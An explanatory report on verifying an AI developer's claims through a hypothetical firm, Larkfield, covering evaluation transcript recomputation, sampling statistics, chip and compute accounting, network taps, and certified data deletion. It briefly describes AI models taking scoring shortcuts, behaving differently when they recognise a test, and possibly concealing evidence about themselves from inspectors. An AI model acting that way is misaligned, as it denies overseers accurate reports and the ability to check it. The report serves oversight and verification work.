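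Karvonen and colleagues tried the method on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, they could tell almost perfectly whether someone had compressed the model's weights to 4 bits per number. Detecting subtler changes took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The basic method did poorly at detecting the smallest changes to the largest model when they pooled results from different types of chip. Matching the hardware solved this, which is a reason to have the inspector on the premises. The team did not test *speculative decoding*, a common way to speed up a model by having a smaller one draft its text, so Larkfield should switch it off for the test.

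The method is also cheap, because the copy processes a finished transcript several times faster than a model can write one. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, checking 300 transcripts of 50,000 tokens each would cost $75. Mathematical proofs could in principle confirm the computation without showing the inspector the weights, but one system that Karvonen and colleagues cite needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, so a 10,000-token transcript would take about 306 days.

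A determined developer could still defeat recomputation in several ways. For example, if Larkfield chose the seeds, it could try a hundred for each task and keep one where the model failed. Recomputation would not detect this, because every transcript would reproduce, so the inspector should choose the seeds.

Recomputation also does not test the inputs. In a hacking test, the model's inputs include replies from the computers it attacks. If Larkfield set up a target that rejected every password, the model would fail, but its transcript would still be genuine. For some tasks, the inspector should rebuild the target and confirm that a known solution works.

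A faster version of DiFR compares compressed records of the model's internal activity and can detect the 4-bit compression from two tokens. But it is unsuited to finding forged transcripts, because Larkfield could invent an answer, run it through the real model, and obtain matching records.

### How many transcripts to check

Suppose Larkfield's records of several months of testing hold 10,000 transcripts. It gives the inspector a hash of each one, and only then does the inspector choose which to check. If Larkfield altered a fraction *f* of them, one random check misses the alterations with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* checks all miss with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one altered transcript is therefore:

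1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of transcripts are altered (*f* = 1%), 300 checks have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one of them. This assumes that a check always exposes an altered transcript. If it does so only half the time, the effective fraction falls to 0.5% and the chance drops to 78%.

The smallest fraction of altered transcripts that the inspector needs to be able to detect depends on the claim. To report a score of 60% when the true score was 70%, Larkfield would have to alter 20 of the 200 transcripts in the final run, or 10%. Checking 29 transcripts from that run at random would give the inspector a 95% chance of finding at least one that was altered. But if the claim is that the model *never* tried to leave its test environment, Larkfield could hide a violation by altering one transcript in 10,000. Three hundred random checks would have a 3% chance of finding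 it, so a person or, more likely, software would have to check all 10,000. No number of checks can reveal a transcript that Larkfield left out of the records.

### When two scores really differ

A score from 200 tasks is an estimate of how the model would do on all tasks of that kind. If the model solves a proportion *p* of *N* tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). For a model that solves 60% of 200 tasks, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/200) = 0.068, or about 7 percentage points, so its true success rate plausibly lies between 53% and 67%.

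The two sides should decide beforehand how to treat the margin. Under a cautious rule, Larkfield passes only if the whole range lies below the 70% limit. A score of 60% then passes, but 65% does not, because its range extends to almost 72%. The highest passing score is 63%, or 126 tasks.

The limit on attempts also matters, because without it Larkfield could repeat the test and report only the lowest score. A model with a true rate of exactly 70% has about a 2% chance of scoring 63% or less by luck in one run. Over twenty runs with new tasks, the chance of at least one such score is about 33%.

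Suppose Larkfield reports 60% and the inspector's run, on 200 different tasks of the same kind, gives 52%. Both scores are uncertain, so the margin for the gap between them is larger than the 6.8-point margin for either one. It is √2 × 6.8, or just under 10 points. The 8-point gap could therefore easily be chance, while a gap of 12 would need an explanation. That explanation could be innocent, since the International Network warns that compressed weights, software bugs or a changed configuration can degrade a model without obvious signs.

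If both runs use the same 200 tasks, a smaller gap can be meaningful, because neither run had easier questions. The inspector should count the tasks whose result changed. Suppose 20 did. By chance, about ten would change in each direction. A split of 14 to 6 would not be unusual, but 15 to 5 changes the score by only 5 percentage points, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time.

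These formulas treat the tasks as independent, so they understate the uncertainty if forty of the tasks involve the same software flaw. NIST has applied more elaborate statistical models to results from 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks, and reports that these statistical models often measure the uncertainty more precisely.

### Whether the tested model is the one in use

A verified score is of little use to customers who receive a different model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) tracked six OpenAI model names over two months, using a code OpenAI supplies to indicate the configuration behind each answer. In 69,600 observations, no name referred to a stable enough configuration, even when it included a date that should have fixed the version.

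Most such changes are routine. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and withdrew it within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested it shortly before couldn't tell whether their findings still applied.

Matching hashes can confirm that Larkfield's customers get the tested weights. But the instructions, filters and tools around the model also affect its behaviour, so the inspector should compare the whole manifest. If Larkfield serves a compressed copy to save money, the inspector should test that copy too.

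In a single visit, inspectors can establish only what the machines held that day. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a continuing check in which the provider publishes a hash of its model, logs about a kilobyte per token, and lets auditors examine random requests. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider could run the proper model only for the kinds of requests outsiders know how to check. Larkfield's inspectors should therefore send some requests from ordinary customer accounts and recompute the answers on the tested checkpoint.

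Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system of this sort, using DiFR and devices that tap network traffic on a rack of Nvidia chips. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, such technology could prove, among other things, that a company is running a model that passed certain evaluations. This is the firm's own account of unfinished work, and one rack holds far fewer chips than Larkfield's 20,000. The system also could not detect a different model running on machines that Larkfield had not declared.

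### What evaluators say a score is worth

An inspector can verify that every transcript is genuine and still certify a misleading number. When METR tested GPT-5.4, it first estimated that the model could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from shortcuts that satisfied the scoring program without doing the work. Excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI. Recomputation would have confirmed the higher figure, because the model did produce those transcripts, so someone also has to read a sample of them.

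Evaluators acknowledged such problems in 2026. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure results are informative beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, said people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that evaluations become less accurate as systems grow more complex. According to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. Models may also behave differently when they recognise they are being tested.

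Official bodies broadly agree. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". The International Network's guidance does not cover tests of AI agents, such as Larkfield's hacking test. These tests need further precautions. MIRI judges in its *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work that in 2026 AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

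Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who chairs AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that evaluation results are nevertheless among the industry's best evidence about safety. That seems right, but an inspector can be more confident in a failed test than in a passed one. If Larkfield's model breaks into 90% of the target systems by legitimate means, it plainly has the skill, but if it breaks into 60%, a better harness or prompt might raise the figure next month.

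### Signing the result

Inspectors should sign their result digitally, so that readers can check who issued it and whether anyone has changed it since, although a signature doesn't show that the result is true. Signing results isn't yet normal practice. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined the evaluation services of three cloud vendors, including Amazon and Google, and found that none of them signs its results cryptographically.

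The result should also state what kind of user the test represents, as ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department, advises. A test that imitates an ordinary customer doesn't show what a skilled attacker could get out of the model. Larkfield's result might read:

- **Claim:** With the agreed tools and budget, the checkpoint with this hash solves fewer than 70% of tasks of the agreed kind at the first attempt.
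- **Result:** Confirmed. The model solved 120 of 200 new tasks, or 60%, with a margin of 7 points.
- **User represented:** A skilled attacker with a budget of 50 million tokens per task. Larkfield's safety filters were off.
- **Checks:** The inspectors chose the tasks and seeds, watched the run, and recomputed 29 transcripts without finding an alteration. They tried 20 of the failed tasks again with better tools, and the model solved one.
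- **Model in use:** On the day of the test, Larkfield's customer service used the same weights. Its safety filters were on.
- **Not covered:** Larger budgets, later versions of the model, and machines that Larkfield did not declare.
- **Not checked:** Larkfield's own earlier test, because the log of that test lacks its first four runs.

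## Checking that the records are complete

The signed result of Larkfield's test covers only the machines that the company declared. The result would still be true if Larkfield had secretly trained a more capable model in a rented data centre. A deletion certificate has the same weakness, since it covers only the disks on Larkfield's list.

Baker and colleagues divide the verification of large-scale AI work into four questions:

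1. Did the declared work happen as declared?
2. Does that work comply with the rules?
3. Did the declared machines also do undeclared work?
4. Are there undeclared machines?

Rerunning a test covers only the first two of the four checks. A developer that wants to cheat has to get past just one of them, and will choose the easiest. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden data centres, their chance of catching a careful cheat is about 20%, and recomputing more transcripts would barely raise it.

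No single record can establish that nothing is missing, but inspectors can compare records that different people keep for different reasons.

| Cross-check | What it can show | What defeats it | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | How many chips the declared sites hold | Chips kept elsewhere, or rented | Yes |
| Purchase and customs records | Chips that the developer bought but did not list | Shell companies, home-made or older chips | Yes |
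| Seals and cameras | Whether anyone opened a cabinet or moved equipment between visits | Counterfeit seals, blind spots, changes made remotely | Yes, but a skilled state might beat them |
| Job logs | Which jobs used which chips, and when | Missing or mislabelled entries | Yes |
| Storage logs | Which files somebody saved, copied or erased | Copies made outside the logged system | Yes |
| Network taps | What data crossed a cable | Cables without a tap, messages hidden in the timing of traffic | Parts are on sale; whole systems are prototypes |
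| Power readings | Roughly how hard the chips worked | Work small enough to fit within the margin of error | Meters exist; converting readings into computing is a prototype |
| Private interviews | Contradictions between people's accounts | Rehearsed answers, or witnesses who know nothing | Yes |
| Whistleblowers | Things that no record contains | A small, loyal group | Yes, in other industries |

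### Counting chips and following purchases

Nuclear inspectors have long done this kind of accounting. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools. One is the *physical inventory listing*, in which a nuclear facility reports the type, quantity, form and location of all its nuclear material, and any changes since the last report. The IAEA compares the listing with its own measurements to see whether anything is missing. Krawec's AI version would be a confidential list of a data centre's chips, servers, memory, storage, and networking and cooling equipment. The list of storage units would also help inspectors check Larkfield's deletion claim.

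If Larkfield had 19,000 chips in January and has since received 1,500 and scrapped 100, it should have 20,400. If the inspector counts 20,000, 400 chips are somewhere else. The inspector should get the number of chips delivered from the supplier, since Larkfield could leave the same chips out of both its purchase file and its inventory.

Krawec rates such inventories as hard to introduce because they would need a central body with the power to demand them. That is probably true between states, but Larkfield's mandate could require the list. Krawec considers a public database the easiest tool to borrow because it needs nobody's consent, and ranks voluntary reporting by developers between the two. The database would collect news, research papers, social media posts and shipping information about AI, much as an internal IAEA database does for nuclear technology. It might reveal a data centre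 that Larkfield had never mentioned, but not one that Larkfield had hidden well.

Tracing chips can take years. According to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 into Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The department requested Nvidia's records in May 2025. Its agents also checked Megaspeed's sites and interviewed businesswoman Alice Huang alongside Singapore police. The case has since become a criminal investigation, which was still open in November 2026.

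A developer can also rent chips, which leaves no purchase to trace. US rules issued that month require overseas data centres that serve companies in China and certain other countries to identify the end users. Inspectors should check for rented chips too, by asking Larkfield for its cloud-computing bills as well as its chip invoices.

Chips could eventually report their own location. Reuters' *Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips* (2025) described a White House plan to explore this, but the technology and cost were still unsettled. US authorities have hidden trackers in selected chip shipments, according to TRT Global's *Ројтерс*, a Macedonian retelling of a Reuters story. The trackers are usually in the packaging, so they show where a box went but not necessarily where the chips are now.

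### Watching the declared machines

Seals and cameras help keep an inventory accurate between visits. Data centres already have security cameras, and the IAEA uses cameras that show signs of tampering. Naci Cankaya of MIRI doubts that any such device will soon withstand a highly capable state. Cankaya's paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, therefore assumes that an agreement between rivals would need continuous physical monitoring, perhaps including vetted guards. For a domestic inspection of Larkfield, numbered seals and an occasional surprise visit would probably be enough.

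A network tap copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it, so it can help show what the chips inside a cabinet are doing, which a seal can't. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on the cables leaving a data centre would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data centre, and that taps on the much busier cables inside would cost roughly 0.2% to 1.5%. A tap on the internal storage network could record which datasets a training run read and which checkpoints it saved, including checkpoints of a model that Larkfield had never declared.

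*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes taps that hash everything entering or leaving an AI cluster. An inspector can later check the developer's stored copy of the traffic against these hashes, without having to keep the traffic.

Taps and sensors record nothing that happened before they were installed. A tap fitted in June can't show where Larkfield copied the disputed logs in March. To find that out, the inspector needs old storage logs or somebody who remembers where the copies went.

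### The Amodo and Lucid prototypes

Amodo, which is building the one-rack pilot, tested how fast a tap could compute hashes. In its *Network Traffic Hashing*, an ordinary server kept up with a link carrying 400 gigabits a second when the packets of data were 1,500 bytes or larger, but fell behind with the smallest packets, of 64 bytes. Some links in leading data centres already carry 800 gigabits a second, and links twice as fast are arriving this year. The tested design would also need roughly one server per link, which would take up a lot of space.

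Amodo is also working on *memory wipes*, which clear everything a machine stores so that no undeclared program or data can remain. In *Memory Wipes*, samdorey estimates that wiping one of Nvidia's newer GB200 machines takes about 24 hours, mostly because its disks are slow. Skipping the disks would reduce this to about 43 minutes, which an inspector could tolerate before an important test, but the disks are an obvious place to hide programs or data.

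The startup Lucid Computing is setting up a test system for people to attack. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project with 16 Nvidia H100 chips at a government-funded research institute. The operator declares its jobs in a signed list, and Lucid's equipment compares the list with power and network readings. One target is to estimate the amount of computing from power use to within 10%. The institute plans the attacks without showing Lucid the plan in advance, and the results will be public even if the system fails.

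Amodo says this testbed is already operating, but Lucid's announcement contains targets and no results. Lucid says the system is not "treaty-grade" and cannot detect undeclared machines. It also cites an Amodo review that rates both physical security and methods for confirming that a tap is properly installed as "not on track". A separate Lucid site in Sunnyvale, California, is free to researchers who will publish their findings. Lucid's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* lists one cabinet there and does not guarantee any AI chips. An inspector at Larkfield could use ideas from both companies, but neither has a finished system to order yet.

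### What employees know

Interviews need no new technology. An inspector can ask ten engineers separately to name every computing cluster they used last year, then check whether any are missing from the inventory. This works less well if the developer chooses whom the inspector interviews, as OpenAI can for Apollo.

A whistleblower chooses to come forward, often at some personal sacrifice, so many programmes offer protection or money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from a tip. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites three whistleblowers who shared $83 million after revealing that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' funds. The paper suggests that inspectors also meet employees regularly in person, in case a developer blocks other ways of reporting.

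A violation is more likely to be reported when more people know about it. If 20 people know about a hidden cluster and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64%. With two people, it is just under 10%. Training a frontier model has usually involved many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. That number may fall as AI takes over more of the work. Some violations also require only one person, such as an engineer who copies a set of logs.

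### Six layers that should fail separately

Baker and colleagues group the main methods into six *layers*. Each layer, if fully developed, could answer all four questions on its own:

1. Security features inside the AI chips produce signed records of what the chips ran.
2. Network taps record the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work.
3. Sensors measure power use and other physical signs, while trusted chips rerun parts of the declared work.
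4. Whistleblower programmes encourage staff to report violations.
5. Interviews may expose violations that staff did not mean to reveal.
6. National intelligence agencies look for violations with or without the other side's cooperation.

The layers should fail independently because they depend on different things. A flaw in a chip's security features would not affect a power meter or stop an engineer from reporting a violation. Suppose three layers each have a 60% chance of detecting a violation. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one detects it is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If they always fail together, the chance stays at 60%. The layers can also strengthen each other, because a state that tampers with chips needs people to do it, and any of them might report it.

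The layers are only partly independent, though. Three loyal conspirators could defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. The taps and the sensors may rely on the same trusted computers to analyse their data, so someone who compromised those computers could defeat both layers.

The technical layers are also unfinished. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around them until research makes substantial progress. They cite a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop in 2020 as a warning about security features in chips. The three layers that rely on people are closer to ready, but their reliability is unclear. A private inspector at Larkfield also has no intelligence agency to draw on.

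Another limit is that Baker and colleagues designed the scheme for work that occupies thousands of chips for months. The scheme could reveal a secret training run, but it probably wouldn't find a copy of Larkfield's logs on a laptop.

### Do 300,000 missing chip-hours matter?

Inspectors can also use compute accounting, which tested Larkfield's claim about its largest training run, to look for undeclared work on the declared machines. Computing leaves nothing to measure afterwards, so the method depends on records made at the time.

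Suppose one of Larkfield's data centres has 10,000 chips. Over 30 days they could supply 10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours. Larkfield's job logs account for 6.9 million, which leaves 300,000, or 4.2%, unexplained.

To convert the missing chip-hours into operations, the inspector needs the chips' speed. UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers* equates 12 million units of a US government measure of processing performance with about 750 H100 chips, or 16,000 units each. The measure multiplies trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each number. With 16-bit numbers, one chip can therefore reach about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the speed assumed for Larkfield's training run, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour. At that top speed, the chips could have performed 300,000 × 3.6 × 10¹⁸ = 1.08 × 10²⁴ operations in the missing time.

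Whether this matters depends on the claim:

- **Larkfield trained no model with more than 10²⁶ operations.** The gap is about 1% of the limit. A gap of this size every month would take almost eight years to add up to a forbidden run. The inspector can report it and accept the claim, unless the declared run already comes within 1% of the limit.
- **Larkfield trained no other model.** The gap matters. Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful models of 2024 at about 10²⁵ operations, so the missing time could hold about a ninth of such a run. That is enough to train a smaller model, or to give an existing one a lot of extra training.
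- **Larkfield ran the agreed test only once.** The gap matters even more. Assume that the model needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token and that the chips run it at a tenth of their top speed. The missing time could then produce 540 billion tokens. One run of 200 tasks uses at most 10 billion, so Larkfield could have secretly repeated the test 54 times.
- **Larkfield deleted the logs.** The accounting is no help, because copying files takes almost no chip time.

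The inspector should next check how the gap is spread across chips and time. If all 10,000 chips stopped for 30 hours, that would suggest a power cut or an upgrade, which staff can easily confirm. If about 417 chips are missing from the job logs for the whole month, that would look more like an undeclared cluster.

Power readings could help show whether those 417 chips were idle, but only if the meters cover individual racks. Across the whole data centre, a 10% error, which is Lucid's target, would amount to 720,000 chip-hours, more than twice the gap.

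Even a good explanation may not be precise enough to verify the claim about the test. A single secret run would need about 5,600 chip-hours, less than 0.1% of the month's total. Inspectors are unlikely to account for chip-hours that precisely, so for this claim they should rely more on the job logs, the storage logs and the engineers.

### Using AI to read the logs

A team of three can't read every log from 10,000 chips. For verification between states, Cankaya expects inspectors to screen millions of pieces of work a day, even with light random sampling, and wants to automate this screening wherever possible. The IAEA's database of public information is a modest precedent. According to Krawec, it uses AI to rank items by relevance, but analysts still confirm or discard every entry.

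Inspectors need the same division of labour, especially because the AI agents that helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack often made mistakes. False alarms alone could overwhelm a small team. An AI system that wrongly flags 0.1% of 10 million log entries produces 10,000 false alarms. Checking them at five minutes each would take 833 hours, so the system should first group its alarms by likely cause.

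The team also needs to estimate how often the AI fails to notice missing records. One inspector could remove 50 jobs from a copy of the log without telling the others. If the AI finds 45 of the gaps, it probably misses about 10% of gaps like these, though it may do much worse when records are hidden in a way the inspectors didn't think to test.

Larkfield's own model is the worst choice for reviewing the logs, even though it has information about the company's systems and the logs would stay in the building. Larkfield could train it to ignore certain job names, and if it is the model under inspection, it might conceal evidence about itself. A competitor's model, running on the competitor's servers, would expose Larkfield's secrets.

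The best option within one country is probably a model whose weights anyone can download. The inspectors would choose the model and run it on a sealed machine at Larkfield, accepting that it may be less capable. Unlike with a human reader, Larkfield could erase what the model had read by wiping the machine afterwards. Baker and colleagues also note that confidentiality is harder to maintain with human testers than with automated checks.

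Rival states would be less willing to share a model. Under Cankaya's rules, neither side trusts software it did not make, unless someone can prove mathematically that it behaves as intended. Nobody can yet do that for a large language model, so the inspecting state would have to bring its own model. The host would then worry that the model's answers might be used to smuggle out secrets. The host could limit the answers to, say, 100 log entry numbers a day, and human inspectors from both sides could look up those entries together.

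## Certifying that stored data have been deleted

An inspection can involve two kinds of deletion, which differ in who has to convince whom that the data are gone. Wiping a sealed machine after the inspection keeps Larkfield's secrets from the inspectors, while deleting the logs of its disputed training run, as Larkfield has promised to do, protects other people from Larkfield.

To confirm that a developer has deleted data, inspectors have to look for copies throughout an organisation they don't run. The host has an easier job when it wants to confirm that inspectors have deleted what they collected, so that a rival will learn nothing further. It knows which machines the inspectors used, and those machines may never have left its building.

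*Secure erasure* means making stored data unrecoverable by overwriting them, destroying their encryption key or destroying the device. A *deletion certificate* is a signed statement of which data were erased, where and how, and what the inspector could not check.

### From the list to the signature

For Larkfield's logs, the procedure would have six steps:

1. **List the data and the places.** Larkfield identifies the log files by name, date and hash. It then lists everywhere that has held them, including backups, caches (temporary copies that speed up access), laptops, and outside suppliers such as cloud companies. The inspectors compare this list with the storage inventory and ask the engineers who worked on the run what is missing.
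2. **Check for duties to keep the data.** A lawyer confirms in writing that no law, court order or investigation requires Larkfield to preserve the logs. If one does, the procedure stops here.
3. **Freeze copying.** Larkfield turns off automatic backups of the affected files and withdraws permission to copy them. The inspectors then go through the list again, because a backup that ran at two in the morning may have added a copy.
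4. **Erase.** Larkfield erases each copy by a method that suits the device, while the inspectors watch.
5. **Test.** The inspectors search for the files' hashes and for distinctive phrases. They also ask an engineer to restore the logs from backup, as if Larkfield had lost them by accident.
6. **Sign.** The certificate covers what the inspectors saw and lists what they did not.

The inspectors need the hashes and phrases before the erasure, since they can't search for a file they have no way of recognising.

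Larkfield says it deleted its logs before the inspectors arrived, so the inspectors missed the fourth step. This can be partly remedied. The inspectors can check backup catalogues, which often keep the names and hashes of deleted files, and Larkfield can again erase the drives that held the logs, this time in front of witnesses. But the inspectors cannot tell from the drives whether anyone copied the logs before the first deletion.

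### Clearing, purging and destroying

The standard reference for erasing storage is NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88). The current edition (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) replaced the 2014 edition in September 2025. It divides erasure methods into three groups, and each has weaknesses on modern storage.

| Method | What it involves | Weakness on solid-state drives | Weakness in cloud storage |
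|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwriting every location that a user can reach, or resetting the device | Old data can survive in cells that ordinary commands don't reach | The customer can't tell which physical drives held earlier versions |
| Purge | Erasing so thoroughly that even an advanced laboratory could not recover the data, while usually leaving the device usable | The drive's built-in erase command works only if the manufacturer implemented it properly | The customer has no access to the drives, so destroying an encryption key may be the only option |
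| Destroy | Melting, burning or otherwise breaking up the device | Shredding becomes less reliable as chips hold more data in less space | The customer can't destroy the supplier's drives, which may also hold other customers' data |

Overwriting a solid-state drive can leave old data behind. Because memory cells wear out, the drive spreads the wear by writing the new version of a file to fresh cells, and it leaves the old version in place until it needs the space. It also has spare cells that users cannot address. Chandramouli and Hibbard's July 2025 draft of the guidelines gives the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of physical capacity, of which the user can reach 900 GB. An engineer could overwrite all 900 GB and leave 124 GB untouched, enough to hold a set of logs.

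Overwriting data more than once doesn't help. Some organisations used to do it dozens of times, but the draft advises against this and recommends purging or destroying the device instead. Strong magnets, once a common way to erase disks, don't work on flash memory. Connolly writes in *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, a commentary for the erasure company Blancco, that the final edition no longer counts magnets as a way to destroy any device.

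Checking a solid-state drive afterwards is also hard. *Security of IoT Device* (2022) calls reading every physical block the most reliable check, but impractical because of the time and cost. *Schemes for Privacy Data Destruction in a NAND Flash Memory* (2020) points out that the search would have to include blocks that no longer belong to any file. The data might also be in the drive's temporary memory. At the salary assumed earlier, an inspector costs about $2,000 a working day, so investigating a drive can easily cost more than replacing it. If only a dozen drives held the logs, Larkfield would do better to melt them.

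Larkfield may resist if the same drives hold data that it needs. The guidelines allow partial erasure but recommend erasing the whole device, since a drive may have moved some of the data out of a failing area without the user noticing. Larkfield can first copy the data it needs to new drives, but the inspectors then have to check that it hasn't copied the logs too.

Inspectors should sample a device's contents after clearing or purging, although under the draft guidelines this is unnecessary unless the organisation requires it. The draft's rule is reasonable for a hospital disposing of old computers, because the hospital wants the data gone. The guidelines are also based on the assumption that the organisation knows where its information is, and they don't cover how to find it. An inspector can't assume that a developer knows where the data are or wants them deleted.

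### Destroying the key instead of the data

If Larkfield encrypted the logs when it first stored them, it can make every encrypted copy unreadable by destroying the key. The guidelines call this *cryptographic erase*. It usually takes a fraction of a second, however large the drive, and it works on copies that nobody can reach, including those in a supplier's backups.

It works only under certain conditions:

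- Larkfield must have encrypted the logs before storing them. If it turned on encryption later, unencrypted versions may remain in old cells.
- It must destroy every copy of the key, including any in a backup or with a third party. If another key protects the first one, destroying that outer key can be enough.
- Nobody must have saved a decrypted copy. An engineer who opened the logs to debug the training run may well have done so.

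In cloud storage, the supplier often manages the encryption keys. The changes NIST lists for the new edition include guidance on when such externally managed keys may be acceptable. Inspectors would still depend on the supplier's account of what it destroyed. A separate industry standard for erasing data in cloud systems was still in development in January 2026, according to *The Storage Security Shake-Up* (2026), a presentation by the storage industry association SNIA.

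A developer that plans ahead can make key destruction much more convincing. It could encrypt each training run's logs under a separate key, so that it can erase one run's logs without erasing the others. It could also split each key with an outside party from the start. To delete the logs, the inspector would then destroy one half of the key and know that half was gone, whatever Larkfield did with the other. The split protects better against a forgotten backup than against a dishonest engineer, who could have copied the whole key when Larkfield used it to read the logs.

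The encrypted data remain after the key is deleted, so the erasure works only as long as the encryption holds. BitRaser, another seller of erasure software, reports that the final guidelines call for a security strength of at least 128 bits, meaning an attacker would have to try about 2¹²⁸ keys. Encryption can also weaken if a drive uses one key for too much data. According to SNIA, the 2025 version of the standard behind most self-encrypting drives recommends at most about one terabyte per key and forbids more than 256 terabytes. Earlier versions set practically no limit.

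AI has made this concern more pressing. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the cipher most drives use, though the attack does not affect any system in use. In early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses matter for stored data. They may matter most where a system uses one of the affected methods to protect its keys.

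Connolly notes that the final guidelines already advise caution about key destruction for data that will stay sensitive for a long time. For Larkfield's logs, the sensible course is to destroy the key at once and then purge or melt the drives. If a rival state copied the encrypted logs years ago, neither measure will stop it from trying to decrypt them later.

### Filling a device with random data

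With all these methods, the inspectors rely on the device or its owner to report that the erasure worked. Computer scientists have developed a different check, the *proof of secure erasure*, which depends on the device having a fixed amount of memory. If 80 GB of random data fills the whole device, no room is left for anything else.

*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) describes a proof of secure erasure for small devices that might carry malicious software. The verifier sends as much random data as the device can hold, and the device stores it over its existing contents. The verifier then asks for the data back. The data must be random because a device could compress anything with a pattern and use the saved space to keep some of its old contents.

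Sending the random data to a wireless sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory took about 59 seconds. Sending it all back would have taken about as long, so Perito and Tsudik looked for a shorter reply. They had the sensor return a fingerprint of the data computed with a secret key, and used the last few bits of the random data as that key. Because the key arrives last, the sensor has to store everything else until then. With an ordinary hash, the sensor could have processed the data piece by piece as it arrived and discarded each piece.

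A less demanding version checks only a random sample of the blocks. Perito and Tsudik use the same formula that applies to sampling transcripts. If a fraction *f* of the blocks is missing, *n* checks find at least one missing block with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

Suppose Larkfield hands over a device with 80 GB of writable memory and secretly keeps 1 GB of logs on it. Only 79 GB of the random data will fit, so 1/80 of the blocks are missing. Each check has a 79/80 chance of landing on a block that the device has. The chance that 400 checks all do so is (79/80)⁴⁰⁰, or 0.65%, so the device has about a 99% chance of failing at least one check.

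The result depends heavily on how much Larkfield is hiding:

| Hidden on the 80 GB device | Chance that 400 checks find it | Checks needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GB | 99% | About 370 |
| 100 MB | 39% | About 3,700 |
| 10 MB | 5% | About 37,000 |

Even for 37,000 checks, the device would return only 150 MB with blocks of 4 kilobytes. But finding a hidden note of 10 kilobytes this way would take so many checks that the inspector could read back the whole device more quickly.

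The published figures are worth recalculating before use. Perito and Tsudik report a detection probability of 99.94% for an example with 5,120 blocks, 51 of them missing, and 512 checks. Their own formula gives about 99.4%, so the chance of missing the hidden data is roughly ten times what their figure implies.

### Help from another machine

The 99% figure assumes that the device cannot fetch the missing blocks from elsewhere. If Larkfield has run a cable from the device to a second computer, that computer can store the random data and supply every answer, and the logs can stay on the device. Perito and Tsudik assume that the device communicates only with the verifier, and suggest jamming its radio. For a server, the inspectors can unplug every cable except their own and check for wireless parts.

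*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) replaces complete isolation of the device with a time limit on its answers. The verifier asks for one random block at a time and rejects any answer that arrives too late to have come from the device. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 metres in a microsecond, so a helper more than 150 metres away can't receive a request and answer it within one microsecond.

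This works better for small devices with fast memory than for a data centre. A solid-state drive may take around 100 microseconds to find a block. In that time a signal can travel through 20 kilometres of optical fibre, so a computer with faster memory several kilometres away could answer just as quickly. A helper in the next rack would be even harder to detect. Unplugging the cables is the better safeguard for Larkfield's drives.

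Bursuc and colleagues also offer versions that require sending less data. The verifier sends a short random seed, from which the device computes enough data to fill its memory. A device that has discarded some of the results needs noticeable time to recompute them, and the verifier detects this delay by timing the device. Bursuc and colleagues prove that this method erases all but a small part of the memory. One earlier method that didn't use timing could guarantee the erasure of only 1/32 of it.

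A proof of secure erasure cannot establish that a solid-state drive holds no old data. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) defines success as filling the device's writable memory, but users cannot write to a drive's spare cells. On the drive with 1,024 GB of physical capacity, the verifier could fill all 900 GB of writable space, get every block back, and still leave old data in the other 124 GB. The paper also distinguishes these proofs from tools that protect data against laboratory recovery. The inspector should therefore purge the drive first and use the proof as an additional check.

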